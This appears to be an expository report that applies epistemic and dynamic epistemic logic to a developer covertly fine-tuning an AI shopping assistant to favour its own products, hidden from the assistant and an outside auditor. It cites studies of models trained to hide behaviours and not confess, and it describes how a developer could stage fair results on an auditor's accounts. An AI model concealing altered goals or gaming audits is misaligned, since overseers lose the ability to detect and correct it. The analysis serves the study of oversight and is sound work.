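# What developers, AI agents and auditors can know about a hidden change to the agent's goals

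## The developer, the agent, the auditor and the levels of knowledge

A hidden change to an AI agent's goals is one that the developer makes without the knowledge of the agent, its auditors, or both. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its users, now usually built on a large language model. Developers can change an agent after its release by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning is covert when the developer hides it from people who would have reason to ask about it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger; otherwise the model behaves as before.

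Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, covers what each party knows about such a change and about the other parties' knowledge. Its modern form goes back to work in the 1950s and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Dynamic epistemic logic, a branch that dates from the late 1980s, studies how knowledge changes, including after events that some parties see and others miss.

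### A company and its assistant

Suppose a company sells household electronics and runs an AI assistant that helps people shop. One weekend the company fine-tunes the assistant to favour the company's own products. It leaves the assistant's written instructions unchanged and tells nobody about the fine-tuning, including the outside auditor who checks every quarter whether the assistant treats products fairly.

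The company is the developer (d), the assistant is the agent (a) and the auditor is u. The statement c means that a modification has occurred, and g means that the agent now has the modified goal. If the company undid the modification a month later, c would stay true but g would be false again. Before the weekend both are false, and all three parties know this, know that the others know it, and so on.

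The company is fictional, and the small models drawn for it below illustrate standard definitions, but researchers have studied the behaviour in real language models. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in language models, includes prompts for "brand bias", which means steering comparisons towards the model's own brand. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours, including self-promotion, and not to confess to them when asked.

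Users seem poorly placed to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book through either a search engine or an AI assistant, with a random fifth of the catalogue designated as sponsored. The assistant's persuasion raised the share of people who picked a sponsored book to 61.2%, compared with 22.4% under ordinary search placement. When the researchers instructed the model to conceal its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%. That model was following written instructions, which the assistant in the running example doesn't have. The example also doesn't describe documented commercial practice. Advertising in major AI assistants as of May 2026 mostly came in clearly labelled units, according to the overview of official documentation in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of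 Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

The developer knows about the weekend's change, and the agent and the auditor do not. Their behavior also depends on higher-order knowledge, which is knowledge about what someone knows. An auditor who knows that the agent is unaware of the change will not take its sincere "nothing has changed" as evidence. If the developer knows that the auditor suspects something, the company may remove traces of the change before the next check. Descriptions of higher-order knowledge in ordinary language become hard to follow after about the third "knows that".

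### Worlds and arrows

Logicians keep track with an epistemic model. It consists of a set of possible worlds, each of which settles the relevant facts, and a set of arrows for each party. An arrow of the auditor's from one world to another means that in the first world, the auditor considers the second possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the rule for knowledge, which for the auditor comes to this:

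K_u c is true at a world w if and only if c is true at every world that u's arrows reach from w.

K_u c reads "the auditor knows that c". The symbol ¬ means "not".

Two circles side by side illustrate the rule. In the left one, w0, nothing has happened, so c and g are false. In the right one, w1, the company has fine-tuned the assistant and both are true. A double ring marks w1 as the actual world. The developer has only a loop at each circle, an arrow from the world to itself, which means the developer can tell which world is actual in either case. The auditor has the same two loops and also an arrow in each direction between the circles.

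From w1, one of the auditor's arrows leads back to w1, where c is true, and the other leads to w0, where c is false. Neither c nor ¬c is true at every world the auditor considers possible, so K_u c and K_u ¬c both fail, and the auditor does not know whether c is true. The developer's only arrow from w1 leads back to w1, so K_d c holds.

An auditor who has watched the assistant recommend the company's kettles still needs the arrow to w0, because a model may favour its maker without any special training to do so. In the experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company went with the identity they had just been given. When told that they were "Kingo", a fictional model, they strongly preferred Ramp AI, the fictional company that had supposedly trained them. Favouritism alone is therefore consistent with both circles. To remove the arrow, the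 auditor needs other evidence, such as a comparison with last quarter's behaviour.

The agent knows c, in the sense used here, if its information rules out every world in which c is false. This definition makes no claim about the agent's inner life. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied it to computers in a network and required only that what a party knows is true and depends on its local history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since.

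### Knowledge and belief

A party can only know what is true, so if the auditor knows c, then c is true. The loops in the drawing ensure this. They mean that every party considers the actual world possible, so anything true at all the worlds a party considers possible is also true at the actual one.

Belief, unlike knowledge, can be false, so we need it to describe hidden changes. The agent has its own arrows on the same two circles, one from w1 to w0 and a loop at w0, with no loop at w1. At w1 the agent therefore considers only w0 possible. It falsely believes that nothing has happened (B_a ¬c, with B for belief). Logicians usually still require beliefs to be consistent, which means that each world must have at least one of the party's arrows leaving it. The agent's beliefs meet this requirement, but they describe the situation before the change.

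The two circles thus show two ways of not knowing that c. The auditor considers both worlds possible, so the change is a suspected hidden change, where "suspected" means only that the auditor has not ruled it out. The agent is sure that nothing happened, so for the agent the change is unsuspected and, unlike the auditor, it has no question to investigate.

### Knowledge about knowledge

The rule applies to any statement, including statements about knowledge. In this drawing, the developer's only arrow from w1 leads back to w1, where the auditor is in doubt, so the developer knows that the auditor is in doubt. The auditor also knows that the agent does not know c, because the agent does not know it in any world in the drawing.

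The parties know more about each other's knowledge than one would expect after a hidden change, because the model has only two worlds. To leave the developer unsure what the auditor knows, we need to add a world in which the facts about the assistant are the same but the auditor's information differs.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives a similar example with cards. Ann and Bob each hold a red card. Ann has told Bob the colour of hers, but she does not know the colour of his. Bob lays his card face down and leaves the room. When he returns, he cannot tell whether Ann has looked at it. He still knows the colour of both cards, but he no longer knows whether Ann does. An auditor who comes back after a quarter is in a similar position, except that the company may have altered the card as well as looked at it. Event models represent such episodes step by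 step and build on the same worlds and arrows.

The audit can be modelled with three worlds. In v1, the actual world, c is true and the auditor has found out. In v2, c is true and the auditor has not found out. In v3, c is false. Each party has an arrow from every world to itself. The developer also has arrows both ways between v1 and v2, because the developer cannot see the auditor's files. The auditor has arrows both ways between v2 and v3, because an auditor who has found nothing cannot tell them apart. At v1 both parties know c, so K_d c and K_u c are true. But the developer considers v2 possible, and the auditor does not know c there, so K_d K_u c is false at v1.

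Worlds v1 and v2 must stay separate even though they agree about every fact concerning the assistant, because merging them would give the auditor an arrow from the actual world to v3 and so remove the auditor's knowledge. Representing higher-order knowledge can require additional worlds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no fixed finite number of worlds is enough for every pattern of knowledge about knowledge.

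### From "everyone knows" to common knowledge

E c means that everyone in a group knows c. Halpern and Moses define the higher levels by repetition. E¹ c is E c, and Eⁿ⁺¹ c means that everyone in the group knows Eⁿ c. If the group is the developer, the agent and the auditor, E¹ c amounts to three statements, one for each party. E² c amounts to nine, including "the auditor knows that the agent knows c" and "the agent knows that the auditor knows c". In general, Eⁿ c amounts to 3ⁿ statements.

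Common knowledge of c, written C c, means that all of these levels hold, for every n. It implies each finite level, and each level implies the ones below it, but the reverse implications need not hold. Halpern and Moses also place two weaker states below these levels. The first is that someone in the group knows c, as the developer does in the running example after the weekend. The second is distributed knowledge, which holds when the parties would know c if they pooled what they know. If the auditor knows that the company replaced the model file on Saturday, and the agent knows that the company replaces the file only when it modifies the assistant, then c is distributed knowledge between them although neither knows it.

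The infinite list of conditions for common knowledge is easy to check on a drawing. Eⁿ c is true at a world if c is true everywhere within n steps, following anyone's arrows in any order. C c is true if c holds at every world reachable in any number of steps. In the row of three worlds, with only the developer and auditor in the group, one step from v1 leads no further than v2, so E c holds at v1. A second step leads to v3, where c is false, so E² c and common knowledge of c both fail at v1. The situation before the weekend is a single world with a loop for each party. No arrow leads from it to a world where c is true, so it is common knowledge that no modification has occurred.

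The term "common knowledge" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) explained how people can rely on one another to follow a custom. Under his definition, which Vromen (2023) quotes in full in *Reasoning with reasons*, a fact is common knowledge if some state of affairs serves as a basis for it. Everyone must have reason to believe that the basis holds, and the basis must indicate to everyone both that everyone has this reason and that the fact is true. If the company read out a notice of the change with the auditor in the room, the reading would be such a basis for the two of them. The definition concerns reasons to believe, and Lewis later called the term unfortunate because the definition doesn't ensure that what people have reason to believe is true.

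The mathematician Robert Aumann gave common knowledge its best-known formal definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He defined it in terms of the possibilities that each person's information leaves open, and used reachability to prove that this definition matches the endless list of "knows that" statements. He gives the example of two people who are present when something happens and see each other there. A hidden change to an agent's goals is nearly the opposite case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the sociologist Morris Friedell gave a mathematical treatment in a 1967 report, before either Lewis or Aumann published theirs.

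The standard models idealise the parties by treating them as knowing every logical consequence of what they know, which no auditor or language model does. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) defends the view that common knowledge belongs to ideally rational people, who differ in kind from ordinary people, and that theories about them do not predict how ordinary people behave. This objection matters most for positive results, because a real auditor may fail to work out something that the auditor in the model knows. But if the auditor's information leaves c open, a real auditor cannot settle c by reasoning better from that information.

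### What one more level changes

In v1, the auditor has found the change. If the developer is convinced that the auditor has found nothing, the company has no reason to interfere with further checks. The auditor can keep sending the assistant the same shopping questions every week and save the answers. The auditor can also ask the company a routine question about recent updates and compare the reply with what the files show.

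Now suppose the developer learns that the auditor knows, and the auditor doesn't notice. The developer can restore the old, fair behaviour on the accounts the auditor uses, and the auditor will mistake the staged results for real ones. If the auditor finds out that the developer knows, it will run the next test from fresh accounts. Once the finding is openly acknowledged, the auditor can no longer surprise the developer, but it can demand an explanation, which earlier would have given the discovery away. At every stage, c is true and both parties know it.

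The muddy children puzzle shows that a task can be possible at one depth of knowledge and impossible at the depth just below. In the version that Halpern and Moses analyse, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice cannot see her own forehead, so she thinks it possible that Bob sees no mud. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice infers from Bob's "no" that he sees mud, which must be on her. Bob reasons in the same way, so both say yes the second time.

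The children already knew what the father told them about the mud, but without his statement they would have kept saying no forever. With k muddy children, Eᵏ of "at least one is muddy" is enough for the proof, but before he speaks they have only Eᵏ⁻¹, which is not enough. Telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped.

Levels of knowledge also matter for disagreement. Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot end up with different ones for an event if their final figures are common knowledge. It is not enough for each to know the other's figure. In his counterexample, one person puts the probability at 1/2 and the other at 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can still differ because the second person thinks the first may be unsure whether the second's figure is 1/3 or 1. A developer and an auditor could likewise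 keep disagreeing about the probability that the assistant is biased, even if each knows the other's estimate.

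## How an event model represents a change of goals

The two circles for the company's assistant show what the parties know after the weekend, but not how their knowledge changed from Friday, when everyone knew that nothing had changed. An event model describes what might have happened over the weekend and what each party thought was happening. A fixed rule called product update combines the event model with what the parties knew on Friday to give what they know on Monday.

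### Drawing events like worlds

In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) extended a 1998 conference paper. They proposed to represent events the way logicians already represented knowledge, as several possibilities with arrows for each party. Earlier logics covered announcements that everyone hears and announcements to groups cut off from the rest. Baltag, Moss and Solecki wanted to cover the cases in between.

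The examples are adapted from the muddy children puzzle. Two dirty children whisper to each other that they do not know whether they are dirty, while a third, clean child lies nearby with her eyes closed. If she is asleep, it does not occur to her that anyone spoke. If she is only pretending, she thinks she heard whispering but cannot be sure, while the other two still believe that she is asleep.

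The model of the situation before the whispering has seven worlds. The model after the pretended sleep has 24, and few people could draw it correctly from scratch. The event has only four possibilities, because the two children either whispered or said nothing, and the third was either listening or asleep. Product update computes the 24 worlds from the seven worlds and the four possibilities.

Whispering does not change who is clean or dirty. Baltag and colleagues mentioned events that change facts as a natural extension, but left them out mostly to keep the basic notions simple. We need such events to represent a modification of the assistant, because the modification makes c and g true. *Logics of Communication and Change* (van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi, 2006) includes them in its definitions, and *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2018) proves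 general results about them.

### The definitions

An event model consists of a finite set of possible events and, for each party, arrows between them. If the auditor has an arrow from event e to event f, then when e happens, the auditor thinks f may be happening. Each event has a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is a statement that must be true at a world for the event to happen there. The postcondition is a finite list of assignments p := φ, where p is a fact and φ is a statement. After the event, p is true if and only if φ was true before it. Facts not on the list keep their values.

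Because φ refers to the situation before the event, one assignment can cover several cases. In an example from van Benthem and colleagues, someone fiddles with a light switch, and the assignment o := ¬o turns the light off if it was on and on if it was off. Most of what follows needs only ⊤, a statement that is always true, and ⊥, one that is always false. These two values are enough in principle, because van Ditmarsch and Kooi showed that every event model has a counterpart that uses only them and always produces equivalent results.

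The null event has the precondition ⊤ and an empty list. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi describe it as nothing happening "except a tick of the clock".

Product update takes an epistemic model and an event model and builds a new epistemic model in three steps:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) for which the precondition of e is true at w.
- A party has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if it had an arrow from w to v and has one from e to f.
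- A fact p is true at (w, e) if and only if the statement that e assigns to p was true at w. If e assigns nothing to p, then p keeps the value it had at w.

The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the event that really happened.

The rule for arrows is based on the assumption that, apart from the preconditions, a party's uncertainty about the world is independent of its uncertainty about the event. But some auditors may suspect a new modification only if they have already found an old one. To represent them, the modeller has to split the new modification into two events, one with the precondition that the auditor has found an old one and one with the precondition that the auditor has not. The definitions allow this because preconditions can be statements about knowledge.

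### One weekend, computed by hand

On Friday there is one world, w, where c and g are false, and each party has a loop at w. Over the weekend, either the modifying event e or the null event n takes place. Event e has the precondition ⊤ and the assignments c := ⊤ and g := ⊤. The company modifies the assistant, so e is the actual event.

The developer can tell events e and n apart, so the developer's only arrows are a loop at each event. The auditor cannot tell them apart, so the auditor has both loops and an arrow in each direction between the events. The agent does not consider that a modification might happen, so it has an arrow from e to n and a loop at n, but no loop at e.

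Both preconditions hold at w, so there are two new worlds, (w, e) and (w, n). The assignments make c and g true at (w, e), and both stay false at (w, n). Every party had a loop at w, so the arrows between the new worlds match those between the events. From (w, e), the developer's arrow leads back to (w, e), the auditor's arrows lead to both worlds, and the agent's only arrow leads to (w, n).

This is the drawing with two circles from before, with (w, e) as w1 and (w, n) as w0.

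The arrows at n matter even though n did not happen, because they determine what the agent believes about the auditor. The agent believes that it is at (w, n), so it is sure that nothing has happened. One of the auditor's arrows from (w, n) leads to (w, e), so the agent also believes that the auditor cannot rule out a modification. For the agent to think that everyone shares its certainty, the event model needs a third event, a null event that every party recognises as null.

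The definitions are standard, but this report works out how they apply to a developer, an agent and an auditor. No published paper appears to apply event models to an AI agent whose developer changes its goals. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) describes dynamic epistemic logic as close to a standard for reasoning about several agents' knowledge and beliefs. The nearest application it mentions combines such reasoning with language models to plan interactions around what a user believes.

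### A window opened in secret

Van Benthem and colleagues give an example of the same form, in which someone opens a window while Alice, Bob and Carol notice nothing. In their event model, one event applies if the window was closed and makes it open, and another applies if it was already open and changes nothing. From both events, all three people have an arrow only to a null event. The person who opened the window is not in the model, so nobody in it knows what happened, whereas the company's developer is included in its model and keeps its loop at e.

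In a variation, someone opens the window and everyone is told that it was open all along. The corresponding story for the assistant would be that it has always favoured the company's products. In the model, people can believe such a cover story without contradiction only if they considered it possible beforehand. On Friday everyone knew that g was false, so an event with the precondition g cannot happen at w. The agent and the auditor would have arrows only to this impossible event, so after the update they would have no arrows. By the rule for belief, they would then believe every statement, including contradictions.

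The change is unsuspected because the agent has no loop at e, but some versions of the logic do not permit a missing loop. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) requires every party's arrows to form an equivalence relation, so every party has a loop at every event. In the paper's example, Bob cannot tell whether Anne has read a letter, but he always considers the truth possible. Such a model can represent an auditor's suspicion but not an agent that is certain of something false.

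### Undoing the change

The same rule applies if the company quietly restores the old goal a month later. The restoring event r has the precondition g and the assignment g := ⊥. Neither the agent nor the auditor considers that r might have happened, so each has an arrow from r to n and a loop at n.

Two worlds and two events make four pairs, but r cannot happen at (w, n), where g is false. The actual world is (w, e) followed by r, where c is true and g is false. The auditor considers two other worlds possible: (w, e) followed by n, where c and g are both true, and (w, n) followed by n, where both are false.

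The auditor rightly suspected the original change, but it is now wrongly certain that if anyone modified the assistant, the assistant still has the modified goal. The agent still believes that it does not have that goal. This belief was false for a month and is now true again, although the agent is still wrong about c.

Each further event can multiply the number of worlds. If the company modifies the assistant on ten weekends in a row, with e and n as the possible events each time, product update produces 1,024 worlds. When neither the agent nor the auditor suspects anything, arrows from the actual world lead to only two of them, the one where the company modified the assistant every weekend and the one where it never did. *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs* (Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale, 2026) introduces a variant of product update that keeps only the worlds reachable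 from the actual one.

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi point out that the framework also assumes perfect recall (the parties forget nothing they have learned) and synchronicity (they all count the same number of steps, including those in which nothing happens). An assistant that starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones does not have perfect recall. Synchronicity fails if an auditor does not know how many chances the company had to retrain the assistant.

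### Reading beliefs off the event

It is possible to find out what a party believes after an event without drawing the new model. Write [E, e]φ for "if e can happen, φ is true after it", where E is the event model. A reduction axiom restates such a claim as a condition on the situation before the event. The one for belief, in van Ditmarsch and Kooi's proof system, comes to this:

The formula [E, e] B_i φ is true if and only if either the precondition of e fails or B_i [E, f] φ is true for every event f that i's arrows reach from e.

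For the agent, the only such f is the null event. So the agent believes φ after the weekend exactly if it believed on Friday that φ would be true after a weekend in which nothing happened. If φ is a plain fact about the assistant, the agent believes it on Monday exactly if it believed it on Friday. The assignments in e do not affect these beliefs, which would be the same whether the company had made the assistant favour its own kettles slightly or refuse to mention any others.

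### The goal as a ranking of worlds

A single fact g can record that the assistant has a new goal, but not which outcomes the assistant now favours. Logicians who study preference use a relation between worlds instead. In a preference model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* defines it, each party has such a relation, and x ≤ y means that the party finds y at least as good as x. The relation must be reflexive, so every world is at least as good as itself, and transitive, so x ≤ y and y ≤ z together imply x ≤ z. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) uses models of this kind for software agents.

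Let h be the statement that the customer buys one of the company's own products. In world x the customer buys the company's kettle, and in world y they buy an equally good one from a rival. A fair assistant is indifferent between the two worlds, so x ≤ y and y ≤ x.

Van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, define several ways to change a ranking. The simplest is a suggestion, written ♯φ, such as a friend's "Let's take a trip!" to someone who does not mind either way. It deletes x ≤ y whenever φ is true at x and false at y, and changes nothing else. After ♯h, the assistant no longer finds the rival's kettle at least as good as the company's. It still finds the company's at least as good as the rival's, so it now strictly prefers the company's.

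A suggestion can also fail to make the assistant prefer outcomes where h is true. If the rival's kettle was better and the assistant started with only x ≤ y, ♯h deletes that link and leaves the two outcomes incomparable. To guarantee the preference, the company needs a stronger operation, which van Benthem and Liu use for default rules. It puts every world where h is true above every world where h is false and keeps the old order within each group.

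Any such operation must produce a proper ranking again, and van Benthem and Liu prove that suggestions do. Reflexivity survives because ♯φ never deletes x ≤ x. For transitivity, suppose that x ≤ y and y ≤ z survive the suggestion but x ≤ z does not. Then φ is true at x and false at z. If φ is true at y, the suggestion would have deleted y ≤ z, and if φ is false at y, it would have deleted x ≤ y, which contradicts the assumption that both survive.

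Self-knowledge is less robust, since an agent can stop knowing its own preferences even if nobody hides anything from it. In another of their examples, someone cannot tell whether they are awake or asleep, but prefers being asleep and knows this. A suggestion in favour of being awake removes the preference for sleep only in the world where they are awake. If the person is asleep, they still prefer sleep but no longer know that they do.

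### Why a substitution on the whole model is public

Van Eijck, in *Yet More Modal Logics of Preference Change and Belief Revision*, treats all such changes in one format. A preference substitution ρ replaces a party's ranking with a new relation, which it defines in terms of the old rankings and the knowledge arrows. [ρ]φ says that φ is true after the replacement. His reduction axiom is:

[ρ][π]φ ↔ [F_ρ(π)][ρ]φ

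Here π is any relation built from knowledge arrows and rankings, and [π]φ says that φ is true at every world to which π leads. F_ρ(π) is the same relation with the new definition of each changed ranking written out, and with any conditions inside π evaluated as they will stand after the change. For the agent's ranking, written pref_a, and for the auditor's knowledge, the axiom gives:

[ρ][pref_a]φ ↔ [ρ(a)][ρ]φ

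[ρ]K_u φ ↔ K_u [ρ]φ

According to the second line, the auditor knows φ after the change if and only if it knew beforehand that φ would be true after the change. Nobody can be unaware of such a change. The substitution rewrites the assistant's ranking at every world of the model, including those the auditor merely considers possible, so the assistant is no longer fair in any world the auditor considers possible.

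Girard, Seligman and Liu found the same problem with beliefs in *General Dynamic Dynamic Logic*. If an operation on the whole model makes one agent believe p, it is a logical truth that everyone else then believes that this agent believes p.

### A separate ranking for each event

We can make the change private by attaching a substitution to each event, just as postconditions attach changes of fact to events. Let event e carry the substitution ♯h, and let event n leave the ranking unchanged. Product update then turns the starting worlds x and y into four worlds: (x, e), (y, e), (x, n) and (y, n). We worked out the following test of this result for this report.

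If the agent compares worlds only within one event, its preferences are transitive, because all the worlds in any chain of comparisons share an event and the ranking for that event is transitive. The assistant prefers the company's kettle at the e-worlds and is indifferent at the n-worlds. Its knowledge arrows lead from the e-worlds to the n-worlds, so after the modification it has a preference but believes that it has none.

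Comparing worlds across events can violate transitivity. Suppose the agent compares two worlds by the ranking for the first world's event. Then (x, e) ≤ (x, n), because x is at least as good as itself, and (x, n) ≤ (y, n), because without the modification the agent is indifferent. Transitivity requires (x, e) ≤ (y, n), but the modified ranking no longer contains x ≤ y. Transitivity also fails if the agent uses the ranking for the second world's event or requires both rankings to agree, because (x, n) ≤ (y, n) and (y, n) ≤ (y, e) hold but (x, n) ≤ (y, e) does not.

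Girard and colleagues keep relations transitive by adding every comparison that a chain of others implies. In this example, doing so would undo the modification. The chain from (x, e) through (x, n) and (y, n) to (y, e) restores (x, e) ≤ (y, e), so the assistant is indifferent again. This happens because the comparisons between e and n run in both directions, whereas the comparisons between events in Girard and colleagues' own example, which concerns how plausible events seem, run in only one.

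Van Eijck had already attached substitutions to events. He considers an event that reverses an agent's preferences but that the agent cannot tell from nothing happening, and concludes that some of the resulting comparisons have no answer. He therefore requires that events which a party cannot tell apart change that party's ranking in the same way. This rules out, among other cases, a person who forgets everything and wrongly believes that nothing has happened, while everyone else knows. The agent's position after the weekend is very close to this, with goals in place of memories. Girard and colleagues likewise want each agent to know about changes to its own state of mind, so the private changes they model are hidden only from others.

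Van Eijck has a good reason for his rule. In his belief revision models, the plausibility ranking also defines what a party knows, so an incoherent ranking damages knowledge too. Van Benthem and Liu keep knowledge and preference separate. If we use their models and allow comparisons only within events, an agent can be unaware that its own ranking has changed. But that agent cannot prefer keeping its old goals to having new ones, because that would be a comparison across events.

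### Why facts are enough here

The rest of the analysis is about who knows or believes c and g, and representing the goal as a preference ranking instead of a fact would not change the conclusions. Product update computes the knowledge arrows in the same way with or without preferences, as long as no precondition mentions preferences. The modified agent is wrong about its own goals in both cases, since it believes either that it does not have the new goal (if g is a fact) or that it is still indifferent (if the goal is a ranking).

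Facts also need no special rule for events that a party cannot tell apart, and the general theorems about postconditions apply to them directly. The drawback is that g is only a label. The logic does not make an assistant recommend more of the company's kettles at a world where g is true, so any link between the modified goal and the assistant's behaviour has to come from evidence about real models.

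## Who notices the change and what each party then believes

In the running example, the auditor suspected a modification over the weekend and the agent did not. The seven event models below cover such differences more systematically, from a change that everybody watches to one that the auditor discovers without the developer realising it. We take the models' structures from the logic literature and apply them to the three parties.

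All seven start from the same Friday as before. Event e again makes c and g true, and n is the null event. Every event has the precondition ⊤, so product update gives one world per event, with the same arrows between worlds as between events. We can therefore read each party's beliefs from the arrows between events. We write "u: e→n" if the auditor has an arrow from e to n.

The fact c makes suspicion easy to express. It is true after a modification and false otherwise, so the auditor suspects a modification if it considers c possible. In their scenarios with the dirty children, Baltag and colleagues could not say in their main language that the third child suspects the others of having spoken, so they introduced a second language, about events.

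### A change in full view

Pattern 1 has a single event, e, at which all three parties have a loop. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi call such an event a public assignment. It leads to a single world where c and g are true, so each party knows both, each knows that the others know, and so on without end. For this to happen, the company would have to modify the agent openly, so that the agent and the auditor both know about the change and each knows that the other knows.

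### Suspicion and certainty

In *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009) use two stories about a coin in a closed box to show how much an outsider's beliefs depend on what she thinks possible. Amina is in a room with the box and does not know which side of the coin is up. In the first story, the door is open and she notices someone telling her friend Bao. She still does not know the answer, but she knows that Bao does. In the second, someone tells Bao outside while the door is shut, and Amina wrongly believes that he does not know either.

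In pattern 2, only the developer sees the change, and the agent and the auditor suspect it:

- d: e→e, n→n
- a and u: e→e, e→n, n→e, n→n

After e, the developer knows c. The agent and the auditor consider both worlds possible, so neither knows whether c is true. In each world the developer can tell which one is actual, and no arrow leads outside these two worlds. It is therefore common knowledge among all three that the developer knows whether c is true and that the agent and the auditor do not.

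Van Ditmarsch and Kooi give a similar example, in which Bill flips a coin under a cup and Anne thinks he may have done so. They call this event public, even though Anne does not see it, because both players consider the actual event possible, both know this, and so on.

Pattern 3 differs only in the arrows of the agent and the auditor:

- d: e→e, n→n
- a and u: e→n, n→n

The developer again knows c, but the agent and the auditor now believe that c is false. Every path along their arrows from e, however long, ends at n. They therefore have a common belief that nothing has happened, and it is false. (Common belief concerns the worlds that one or more steps reach. Common knowledge also includes the actual world, so it cannot be false.)

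The agent and the auditor also believe that the developer agrees with them, because the developer's only arrow from n is a loop. So even in pattern 3 everyone believes that the developer knows whether c is true, though the agent and the auditor think it is false. If those two compared their beliefs, they would find that they agreed, but their agreement would not be evidence about whether the company had modified the assistant.

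A party that does not suspect a hidden change can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. Smets, in *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, describes a muddy children puzzle with four children, three of them dirty. After the first round of answers, two of the dirty children secretly tell each other that they are dirty, so both can answer in the second round. The third dirty child does not suspect cheating. She knows that if those two were the only dirty children, they would be able to answer in that round, so she wrongly concludes that she is clean. An auditor in pattern 3 who notices that the company's kettles are selling better may conclude, just as logically, that customers have started to prefer them.

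The running example combines the two patterns. The auditor has the arrows of pattern 2 and the agent has those of pattern 3.

### From knowledge to mere belief

On Friday the agent knew that c was false. On Monday, in pattern 3, it is equally convinced, but c is now true, so the agent has a false belief instead of knowledge. It did not lose any information or make a mistake in reasoning. Its belief is false because the actual world has changed, while its only arrow still leads to a world like Friday's.

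In the diagram, the agent no longer has a loop at the actual world, which means it does not consider that world possible. Baltag and colleagues noticed the same gap in their model of a child who sleeps while the others whisper, and took it as a sign that something strange was going on. The agent's beliefs about facts that the event did not change, such as the price of a kettle, are still true.

The arrows in pattern 3 stand for belief, but we can also work out from them what each party knows. Smets points out that the belief arrows determine the knowledge arrows if a party's beliefs are consistent and it is right about which beliefs it holds. In their chapter, Baltag and colleagues give a simple procedure for this, which is to draw knowledge arrows both ways between two worlds if the party's belief arrows lead from both to the same worlds.

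The agent's belief arrows from e and n both lead to n, so its knowledge arrows connect the two worlds. The same is true of the auditor. The developer's belief arrows from e and n lead to different worlds, so the developer can still tell e and n apart. These knowledge arrows are the same as in pattern 2. The parties therefore know the same things about c and about each other's knowledge in both patterns, and the patterns differ in what the parties believe.

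In pattern 2 the auditor knows that it does not know whether c is true. Oddly, the same must then hold in pattern 3, where the auditor is sure that nothing has happened. Baltag and colleagues accept this for Amina, assuming she is aware that her belief about Bao could be wrong.

That assumption seems too generous for an auditor that has never considered the possibility of a modification. Smets notes that, in ordinary usage, people can believe they know something when they do not, and that a weaker notion of knowledge allows for this. We can represent this auditor by removing its knowledge arrow from n to e and keeping the one from e to n. The auditor then still does not know that c is false, but it believes that it knows this. The belief arrows are the same in both versions, and what follows depends mainly on them.

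### Why knowledge alone is not enough

Pattern 3 cannot be represented using only models of knowledge, though these would be simpler. In such models every party has a loop everywhere, so they never produce a false belief.

Suppose a party has a loop at every world before the event and at every event. If an event e can happen in a world w, the party has an arrow from w to w and one from e to e, so product update gives it an arrow from (w, e) to (w, e). The party therefore has a loop at every world after the event, including the actual one, so it can believe only what is true. The same argument applies to each later event of this kind, so no series of them can make the party believe something false.

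If we repair pattern 3 by adding the missing loop at e, we also have to add an arrow from n to e, because models of knowledge normally require arrows to run both ways. This produces pattern 2, so a modeller who allows only knowledge has to give the auditor a suspicion it does not have.

Many authors do make this restriction. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, de Haan and van de Pol (2018) consider only models of knowledge. In *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022) say that the textbook *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* restricts its event models in the same way. Baltag, Moss and Solecki's own definition has no such requirement, so it can cover events such as cheating in a game.

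Models of belief also have a drawback, which is that an update can leave a party with no possible worlds at all, as in the cover story that the assistant had always favoured the company's products. This cannot happen in the seven patterns, because the precondition ⊤ never rules out a world. *Arrow Update Synthesis* (2018) calls an update S5-preserving if it always turns a model of knowledge into another model of knowledge, and KD45-preserving if it does the same for models of consistent belief. (S5 and KD45 are logicians' names for the two classes of model.) The argument about loops is the main step in showing that event models of knowledge are S5-preserving. Because of the drawback above, event models of belief are not always KD45-preserving.

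### One other party is in on it

Pattern 4 describes a planned test. The company and the auditor agree to give the assistant the modified goal and see how it behaves, and the assistant suspects nothing:

- d and u: e→e, n→n
- a: e→n, n→n

It is common knowledge between the developer and the auditor that the agent's goals have been changed and that the agent believes they haven't. The agent also believes that the developer and the auditor think nothing has changed.

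The two children who whisper while the third is asleep are in this situation. Baltag and colleagues assume that the whispering children have common knowledge that the third suspects nothing. Pattern 4 includes the same assumption, so it does not fit a test in which the developer and the auditor wonder whether the assistant has noticed.

Pattern 5 exchanges the agent and the auditor:

- d and a: e→e, n→n
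- u: e→n, n→n

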